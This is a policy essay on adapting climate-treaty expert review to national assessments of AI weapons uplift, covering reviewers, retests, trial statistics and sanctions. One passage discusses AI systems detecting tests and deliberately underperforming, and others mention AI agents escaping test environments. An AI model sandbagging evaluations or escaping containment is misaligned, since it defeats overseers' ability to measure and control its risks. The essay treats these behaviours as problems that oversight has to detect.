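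A factor that converted a test score into uplift would be even more useful, because question-and-answer tests are much cheaper than trials. Coal's emission factor follows from its carbon content, but no comparable relationship between test scores and uplift is known. Hong and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that researchers have hardly studied whether high scores on biology tests lead to better work in the laboratory. In their own trial, AI systems that had outscored experts on such tests made no clear difference to how many novices finished the core tasks.

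## Which review steps carry over to uplift findings

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for international experts to review national uplift findings the way they review greenhouse gas inventories. Writers who draw on climate policy for ideas about AI have mostly borrowed other parts of it. The judgments below are therefore based on the climate record and on argument.

### What AI proposals have borrowed from climate policy

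The closest idea is the "AI Paris Agreement" that Palacio (2026), a former Spanish foreign minister, proposed in *What AI Governance Demands*. It would combine the voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation of the Paris Agreement with the testing and limits of nuclear treaties. She calls for shared evaluation standards and independent testing of dangerous systems in the full text, which Pearls and Irritations reprinted as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*. She does not explain how other governments would check a national assessment.

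Other writers take different lessons from climate policy. According to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, most experts who compare AI with climate policy want a body like the IPCC to follow developments in AI. The China-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) also presents scientific assessment as the lesson of climate policy, but draws its lessons on compliance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* compares AI summits with the yearly climate conferences. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, mentions climate agreements and arms control as cases where verification was central.

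In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes that regulators cap computing power and let developers trade permits for it. He prefers this to judging what an AI system can do, because outsiders can verify computing power "much as carbon emissions can be measured at the smokestack". But most emissions figures are calculated, and computing power resembles only the activity data in that calculation. Nobody has a factor that converts computing power into uplift. Christoph's permits would also depend on independent evaluations of each developer's risks and safeguards, so the scheme would still require difficult judgements.

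Security treaties are a more common model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency to monitor national AI rules, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws on agreements about technologies with both civilian and military uses. These treaties suit things that inspectors can count, such as chips or kilograms of uranium. An uplift finding is an estimate that depends on tests and judgement, so a greenhouse gas inventory is a closer comparison.

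### Verdicts on ten steps

Of the ten main steps in the climate review, two would work for uplift findings almost as they are, six would need changes, and two would fail.

| Step | Verdict | Main reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Common template | Needs changing | Add codes for dangerous details, and update it often |
| Review of the national system | Works | Use the Kyoto version, which covered competence |
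| Trained reviewers in a personal capacity | Needs changing | Check their security and their ties to developers |
| Written questions | Works | No change needed |
| In-country visits | Needs changing | Make them routine, and include a retest |
| Comparison across countries | Fails | Success rates have no natural common value |
| Recalculation | Needs changing | Retest when the old data are not enough |
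| Cautious substitute values | Fails in most cases | Reviewers usually have nothing to calculate one from |
| Follow-up | Needs changing | Set deadlines in weeks |
| Publication | Needs changing | Withhold details that would help an attacker |

### The template

A common template is useful even before governments agree on a method, because it makes gaps easy to see. AI companies already have one under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Brookings describes as 39 questions in seven sections. The framework opened in February 2025, and 20 organisations in seven countries reported that year, according to *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*. The questions concern practices, such as how an organisation identifies and assesses risks, so a reviewer would have few figures to recalculate.

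A template for uplift findings would need at least the following:

- the number of people or attempts in each group, and the number of successes;
- the version of the AI system, the test dates and the safeguards in force;
- the elicitation methods;
- the wording of the threshold, and the results that would have reversed the verdict.

A review of AI uplift assessments could keep the rule from climate reporting that every cell in a reporting table must contain a number or a code. One code could mean that the authority did not run the test, another that the result is a commercial secret, and a third that publishing the result would help an attacker. Reviewers could then ask the country to justify each code.

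Governments would still have to agree on what goes into the cells. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed and finds its measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions much less developed than the rest.

### The national system and the reviewers

Reviewers would examine the institution behind a finding much as they did under Kyoto. This step would matter more for AI, because they would have fewer ways to check the result itself. They would ask who ran the tests, whether the testers could switch off the safeguards, whether the developer could edit the report and who keeps the logs. Greece's inventory work broke down when a contract ended, and an authority that relied on one developer or one outside laboratory could be just as vulnerable.

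Reviewers would have to talk to the staff to get reliable answers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries' capacity for cross-border enforcement from public searches, such as searches for cooperation agreements with other countries. Reviewers can't tell from the existence of an arrangement whether competent people run it. Even after interviews, two teams might judge similar offices differently, as under Kyoto.

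The rules for reviewers would need more work. AI reviewers could take exams, declare conflicts of interest and promise secrecy, as climate experts do, but a leak could be far more harmful. The log of a successful red-teaming session might give an attacker usable instructions, whereas leaking a factory's production figures would damage a business.

Independent reviewers would also be harder to find. Many of the people who can judge these tests work for AI developers, their contractors or security agencies. An official from an intelligence service can hardly act in a purely personal capacity. An agreement would probably need to require security checks for reviewers and exclude anyone with recent ties to the developer. It might also let a country reject a few reviewers, but not so many that it could choose its own team.

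In the climate system, a few specialists can serve many review teams. A team with a difficult technical question can refer it, through the secretariat official who manages the review, to what the UNFCCC calls a knowledge hub. An AI review team could likewise consist mainly of statisticians and testing experts from many countries, and refer questions about pathogens or malicious code to a small group of vetted specialists.

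### Written questions and visits

Written questions can carry over unchanged. A reviewer can ask about an uplift trial as precisely as about emissions from household coal, by naming the task, the participant group and the version of the AI system, and by asking only about the country's own work. The exchange would stay private, as it does in inventory reviews, so officials could explain a weakness in their tests without making it public.

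Visits would have to become routine, because much of the evidence could not leave the country. Logs of successful attacks and questions about pathogens are dangerous, and the design of an unreleased AI system is valuable to competitors and foreign governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, lists leaks of sensitive information as a risk of verification.

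Climate reviewers already read some confidential data under the supervision of the country's officials. For AI, one or two vetted reviewers could read the full logs the same way and tell their colleagues only whether the logs support the reported figures. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also considers privacy-preserving computation, which lets a computer run an agreed calculation without revealing the underlying data. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026), from the US research institute MIRI, warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

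A visiting AI team could also pick a sample of tasks, watch the authority's staff rerun them on the same AI system, and compare the results with the report. Climate teams have no equivalent check because last year's coal can't be burned again. The authority would need to have kept the tested version, and the team would need evidence that this was the version people use. MIRI treats identifying the model as a separate problem from testing it well.

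A retest can still mislead if the AI system detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Training might produce similar behaviour in an AI system without anyone intending it. The scores and logs would then be genuine, and reviewers would find nothing wrong with them.

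Reviewers could ask whether the authority had looked for signs that the system performed below its ability during testing, such as remarks in the logs about being tested. They could also retest the system with tasks that look like ordinary use. A much better result on the retest would be strong evidence of underperformance in the original tests, but a similar result would not prove that the tests had shown the system's full ability.

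### Comparison without a cross-check

Countries report similar emission factors for the same type of coal because its carbon content varies little. But success rates in uplift trials depend on whom the authority recruits, how hard the task is and what counts as a pass. One country could report that 5 percent of people without AI completed a task, another could report 30 percent, and both could be right. A program that searched for unusual values would mostly find differences in test design.

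Climate reviewers can also check a figure against fuel statistics that governments collect for other purposes, and scientists have been able to check HFC-23 figures against atmospheric measurements. Every uplift figure would come from tests that the authority ran, commissioned or accepted from a developer. Reviewers could check whether these figures agreed with one another, but figures from a weak test will also agree if staff recorded them carefully.

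Some outside information could help reviewers. Belfield's proposals for national rules include usage reports from data centres, which might reveal a large AI system that a country had never assessed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) suggests audit trails that are hard to falsify and protection for whistleblowers, and holds that developers' own reports do not replace external oversight. These measures are better at detecting concealment than at detecting an honest test done badly because the testers lacked skill.

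Two countries do not normally estimate the same emissions, but two authorities can test the same AI system, and reviewers could compare their results. If one found that AI made success 1.1 times as likely and the other found 2.4 times, on the same tasks and with enough participants to rule out chance, reviewers would have a real disagreement to investigate. Government institutes have had some practice at this in their joint exercises. But authorities that use the same method may miss the same problems, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than a match between emissions estimates based on fuel sales and those based on air measurements.

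### Findings that go out of date

Climate reviewers can work slowly because emissions figures stay relevant to the year they cover. A country's latest figures may be for a year up to two years before it submits its report, or three years if it is a developing country that needs the flexibility. UN Climate Change's *Transparency under the Paris Agreement* (2025) describes the expert reviews of early Paris reports in 2025. Emissions figures for 2022 were two to three years old by then.

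AI systems change much faster. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, two years contain six doublings:

2⁶ = 64 times

Task length here means the time a skilled person would need for the tasks, and uplift need not grow at the same rate. But on the climate timetable, reviewers would mostly be judging AI systems that developers had already replaced. Even during a single Paris review, which takes six and a half months, task length would roughly triple. An old finding would still be useful for a system that people had downloaded and kept.

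An AI review would therefore have to start when a developer plans a release, rather than on a fixed date every two years. With reviewers on standby, it might take six weeks: one each for the questions, the answers, the visit, the draft, the country's comments and the final text. A small authority would struggle to find its records in a week. A faster review would also not shorten the tests, and the laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks.

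The method would also need updating far more often than the Paris reporting rules do, which can go ten years before their first official review. MIRI judges that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Governments could settle the definitions and thresholds and let a technical body revise the list of tests every few months.

After each revision, an authority would have to decide what to do about earlier findings. It could apply a new threshold to old trial data. But if the revision introduced a better elicitation method, the authority would have to run the AI system again with new participants, because the original ones would have practised the task.

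A workable rule might require authorities to recalculate findings when the old data allow it, retest systems still in wide use, and state that the remaining findings are no longer comparable. Findings would also need an expiry date, because a developer can give an AI system new tools or change its safeguards after the tests.

### Substitutes, follow-up and publication

Kyoto review teams usually calculated substitute estimates from default values and uncertainty ranges, which reviewers of AI uplift assessments would lack. If a trial was sound but too small, reviewers could still calculate a cautious value from the country's own data, because a confidence interval covers chance differences in who took part. But the interval doesn't cover how much more the system could have done with better elicitation, so reviewers would have no basis for a cautious value if the elicitation was poor.

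Reviewers could still replace a finding of "no uplift" with "uplift not ruled out." This requires no default value, and it keeps the Kyoto principle that a country should not benefit from weak evidence.

Reviewers could mark earlier recommendations as resolved, not resolved or "addressing", as climate reviewers do. They could not wait two years for the next report to check progress, because the AI system might no longer be in use by then. Recommendations should mainly concern methods that the authority will use again, such as how it records failed attempts. A gap that affects the verdict on a current system would need to be fixed within a few weeks. With so few vetted experts, it would be hard to keep the Paris Agreement rule that a different team must carry out the next review, but the lead reviewers could at least change.

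Publishing findings is harder for AI uplift than for emissions. If a government reported publicly that an AI system greatly helps with a particular step in making a weapon, attackers would learn which system to use and for what. A report of no uplift carries little such risk, so a government might publish its reassuring findings in full and keep the others secret.

To prevent this, the rules could require a public summary of every finding in the same format, covering the verdict, the type of weapon or attack, the quality of the evidence and the recommendations. In urgent cases, publication could wait until the developer had fixed its safeguards. Only vetted reviewers would see the tasks and logs, so the public would have to trust their conclusions, as it already does with confidential emissions data.

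### An invented review of "no uplift"

Suppose an agreement sets the threshold at a doubling of the success rate. A country tests a new AI system on a laboratory exercise that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon, and reports "no uplift" because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 40 | 44 |
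| People in the results | 40 | 40 |
| Completed the exercise | 2 (5%) | 4 (10%) |

The reviewers can calculate the ratio of the success rates, which is 2.0, and its uncertainty. The usual formula works with the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √(1/2 − 1/40 + 1/4 − 1/40) = 0.84

95% interval = 2.0 × e^(±1.96 × 0.84) = about 0.4 to 10

The AI system might have cut the success rate by more than half or multiplied it by ten. The best estimate is exactly at the threshold. If one success had occurred in the other group instead, each group would have had three and the ratio would have been 1.0.

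The reviewers can also calculate how large an effect the trial could detect. With two successes in the group without AI, the other group would have needed nine, or 4.5 times as many, for the difference to be significant under a standard exact test. An AI system that tripled people's chances of success would probably still have led to a report of "no uplift". The authority would have needed about 430 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 5 to 10 percent.

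The report also leaves out four people from the group with AI. If all four had completed the exercise, the group's success rate would be 8 in 44, and the ratio would be 3.6. If none had, the ratio would be 1.8.

The team could find all of this without leaving home. It would then send questions such as these:

- The results cover 40 of the 44 people who enrolled in the group with AI. When and why did the other four leave, and did staff assess their work?
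- Which version of the AI system did participants use, and which safeguards were active?
- How much training did participants have in using it, and how often did each person use it?
- Which other elicitation methods did the authority try, and what were the results?
- Which results would have led the authority to report uplift above the threshold, and when did it adopt that rule?

Suppose the country replies that the four people left before the exercise began, and sends attendance records that settle the first question. It also says the safeguards were active, as they are in the public product, so the finding would apply only to people who do not get around them. Finally, it says it had decided beforehand to report uplift only if the difference was statistically significant. That would mean the rule was not changed to suit the result, but it was still unsuitable for such a small trial.

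During a visit, a vetted reviewer could read the participants' conversations with the AI system. The reviewer might find that 12 of the 40 people hardly used it and that it refused a third of the others' questions. Neither fact would appear in the report's totals, and both would suggest that a determined user could gain more than the study found. The team could also ask the staff in private whether anyone had pressured them to report "no uplift".

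Only a retest could show what the AI system can do for skilled users, but it need not repeat the whole trial. With the safeguards off, experts could ask the system for help at the points where participants had failed, and rate its advice. Good advice would suggest that the trial had understated the system's potential. It would not provide a new success rate, because novices might misunderstand the advice or carry it out badly.

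For a cautious substitute, the team could follow Kyoto and use the 75th percentile of the range:

2.0 × e^(0.674 × 0.84) = about 3.5

This value is well above the threshold, but it would make a poor official finding because the same calculation gives about 2.6 for a trial with one success in each group of 40. A country could therefore exceed the threshold without any sign of uplift in its data. A larger trial would reduce the problem. With 1,000 people in each group and success rates of 5 and 7.5 percent, the cautious value would be about 1.7.

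The team would do better to write its substitute finding in words:

> The trial does not rule out uplift above the threshold, because the best estimate equals the threshold and the trial was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. The results apply only to the version with active safeguards. Until the country supplies stronger evidence, other countries should treat uplift above the threshold as possible.

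The country would keep its figures in its report, as it does under the Paris Agreement, but not its conclusion that the AI system does not exceed the threshold. The reviewers could not declare that the system exceeds it, because six successes among 80 people are too few to support either conclusion.

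## What could follow when an AI review finds a failure

Reviewers might reject a country's finding of "no uplift" because its trial was too small, as in the invented case with 40 people in each group. The country might then run a better trial or do nothing, and an agreement has to provide for both. Some responses to the failure need only the reviewers' report, but the harsher ones work only if the country gets something from the agreement that others can take away.

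### Six responses, from mild to severe

The mildest response is a private recommendation. Climate reviewers mention trivial errors to a country informally, and AI reviewers could do the same with a missing test date. Officials could then fix the error without embarrassment, and attackers would learn nothing. But other governments would keep relying on the assessment's conclusion, so reviewers should not keep an error private if it could change that conclusion.

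A published recommendation lets other governments take precautions and puts some pressure on the country under review. The pressure is weak if few people read the report, as the public questioning under the Paris Agreement has shown. Attackers might also read the report to find badly tested systems that could be worth trying.

Capacity building suits an authority that wants to do better but lacks statisticians or vetted specialists. It is slow, and training people to test for weapons uplift also teaches them what a weapon-maker needs. It doesn't help when a government has the experts but doesn't want to know the answer.

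Reviewers could also declare the finding unproven, so that other countries treat uplift above the threshold as possible. This would protect people immediately, without proof that the system is dangerous. But few authorities could afford trials with 430 people in each group, and if reviewers marked nearly every finding as unproven, governments would soon ignore the label. Reviewers from a rival country could also keep asking for more evidence. Reviewers should therefore have to state what evidence would settle the matter.

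Losing a shared benefit gives a reluctant government a reason to act. It can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong, and a government that finds the loss too great can leave, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol.

The last resort is to refer the case to a political body, such as a meeting of all member states. Only governments can respond to a country that refuses visits or hides results. But they may drop the case in exchange for concessions on tariffs or military bases, and powerful members can usually block a decision. The United States and China, for example, both have a veto in the UN Security Council.

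### What an agreement could withhold

Suspension could work as a sanction under Kyoto because membership included a right to trade emissions, which the enforcement branch could withhold from Greece and later restore. An AI agreement would need a similar benefit, one that the country values more than it dislikes complying, that the other members control, and that they can return soon after the country repairs the fault. States with leading developers can build and sell AI systems without any treaty, so the benefit would have to be something other than permission to do so.

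**Recognition of assessments.** Members could agree to accept one another's uplift findings instead of each demanding its own tests before a system goes on sale. If reviewers found an authority's work unsound, the others would stop accepting its findings until the work improved.

In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly judges whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. The downgrade concerned the country's regulator rather than any particular airline, but Mexican airlines could not add new US flights until September 2023. They could keep their existing ones.

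An AI agreement could soften the penalty further by letting developers in a suspended country have their systems tested by another member's authority. The developers could keep selling, but foreign officials would be testing the country's most advanced systems, which its government would not want.

Recognition of another country's uplift findings has value only if countries require such findings. A small country that stopped recognising American findings would have to test the systems itself or do without them. A threat to withdraw recognition would be credible only if several large markets acted together.

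**Access to markets.** The EU has the most relevant powers. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate general-purpose models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. In extreme cases, the EU could also restrict, withdraw or recall models, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

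So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, said investigations were also possible.

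These powers would need changes before they could support an international review. They apply to companies, and a foreign government doesn't break the AI Act by running a poor assessment. Whether they apply before a product launch is also disputed. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt whether the Act covers incidents in tests of unreleased models, while a Commission official argues that it can if the effects reach the EU market. The EU also can't close its market to a system nobody sells there, such as one a developer reserves for its own government.

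Losing this market would hurt the United States, because its leading developers sell there, but it might retaliate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A finding by international reviewers would give the EU a more neutral reason for a restriction than its own opinion, though the US government might not accept that distinction.

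**Access to advanced chips.** In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence for covered chips if they give companies based in China and certain other countries access to computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

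The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company that meets reporting requirements. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that US officials deciding on a licence consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. Access to chips therefore already depends partly on the quality of a national institution. In principle, a supplier could consider a country's uplift assessments in the same way.

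But the United States makes these decisions alone and case by case. A country that improved its controls would have no independent reviewers to confirm the improvement and no right to a licence. The sanction also could not apply to the United States itself, and it would have limited effect on China, which the United States already denies the best chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own. But he also thought China was probably many years behind, and Beijing's objections to the new rule suggest that access still matters to it.

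| Benefit | Who could withhold it | Would a state with leading developers feel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of assessments | Any member, but effectively only a group of large markets | Yes, if those markets require uplift findings |
| Access to markets | The EU now, and other large markets if they pass similar laws | The United States would, but it could retaliate |
| Access to advanced chips | Mainly the United States | The United States would not, and China only partly |

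Recognition is the best of the three because members could share control of it and restore it as soon as an authority had improved. It would still need the support of laws like the EU's. Chip controls would mostly punish countries that buy chips but build few leading AI systems, and these countries are the least likely to be hiding a dangerous system.

### Penalise the institution, correct the finding

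Kyoto dealt with a bad figure by adjusting it and with a bad institution by suspending the country. There is an even better case for this division in AI, because competent authorities will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an authority makes 20 findings a year and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one wrong finding in a year is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 percent

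If every wrong finding led to a penalty, most of the active authorities would soon face one, and those that assessed the most systems would be penalized most. Authorities would also learn to report uplift whenever they were unsure, which would make their findings less useful. And an authority might be penalized for a finding that was reasonable when it was made, because a later team with better elicitation methods overturned it.

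Penalties make more sense for faults that an authority controls. It can choose whether to keep its logs, protect its testers from political pressure, give reviewers access and act on earlier recommendations. If it repeatedly fails to do these things, nobody can rely on even its correct findings.

The weakness of this approach is that a well-run authority can still clear a very dangerous system. In that case, the remedy should apply to the system. The reviewers should declare the finding unproven, and other countries should ask for stronger safeguards or keep the product off their markets. They need not wait to find out whether anyone was at fault. Repairing an institution took many months under Kyoto, which is too long to leave people exposed to a dangerous system.

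### Whether the reviewers should also judge

In the EU, the AI Office both investigates companies and fines them, which saves time and means that the people who decide know the evidence. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), and companies can challenge its fines in the EU's courts.

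States are unlikely to accept penalties, and no court would automatically be able to hear their appeals. Testers would also be less open with reviewers who could punish their country, as inventory officials were under Kyoto. A reviewer's own government might gain from a penalty if its developers compete with those of the country under review.

Completely separating the reviewers from the judges would be slow. Kyoto's fast procedure could take about 14 weeks, and the judges would need clearance to see the same sensitive evidence as the reviewers. It would be better if the reviewers' conclusion that a finding is unproven took effect immediately, and a separate panel with legal and technical members decided on any loss of benefits.

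The panel's voting rule would be hard to design. Under Kyoto, a decision needed a majority of the members from developed countries and a majority of the other members. If an AI agreement required a majority of the states with leading developers, and only the United States and China were in that group, either could block a decision against itself. Without such a rule, both might refuse to join.

### Help first, or penalties first

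A system that offers help and imposes no penalties would attract more states, as the Paris Agreement did, and an AI agreement may have to take the same approach. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed any form of global regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. An agreement with strong penalties would therefore probably start without the United States, the country whose findings matter most.

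States might also disclose more. The EU's experience suggests that a legal duty to report, backed by fines, is not enough, partly because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

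The main objection is that correct AI assessments do not offset a wrong one. If one of 100 equally large emitters understated its emissions by a tenth, the world total would be only 0.1 percent too low, and a later report could correct it. But if one of 100 authorities wrongly cleared an AI system that could help someone start an epidemic, the other 99 correct findings would offer no protection, and no one could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

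This objection is a good reason not to rely on recommendations alone, but it supports better access for reviewers and rapid precautions more than it supports harsh penalties. Like Kyoto's adjustments, penalties deter little when detection is unlikely, and they can make detection less likely by giving officials more reason to hide failures.

A reasonable compromise would be not to penalize a country for errors it reports itself, but still to treat the affected finding as unproven. The country would lose recognition only if it refused access, concealed results or failed to fix serious faults in its institution by a deadline.

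### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

Two arrangements announced in September 2026 might look like starting points, but neither provides for the review of national findings.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) is a voluntary commitment by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to monitor its models for risks, including biological, chemical and cyber risks, and have an internal team check its controls. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

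The auditors would check whether a company's controls work. No government has to make an uplift finding, and no other country takes part. The accord also has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though her company sells AI assessments.

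The official purpose of the US–China intergovernmental dialogue is to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

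Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump rejected global rules at the summit, but he also said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

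Before the meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This plan, the most relevant part of the dialogue, could help them develop a common method, which reviewers would need. But each government could describe how it tests AI systems without sharing any results.
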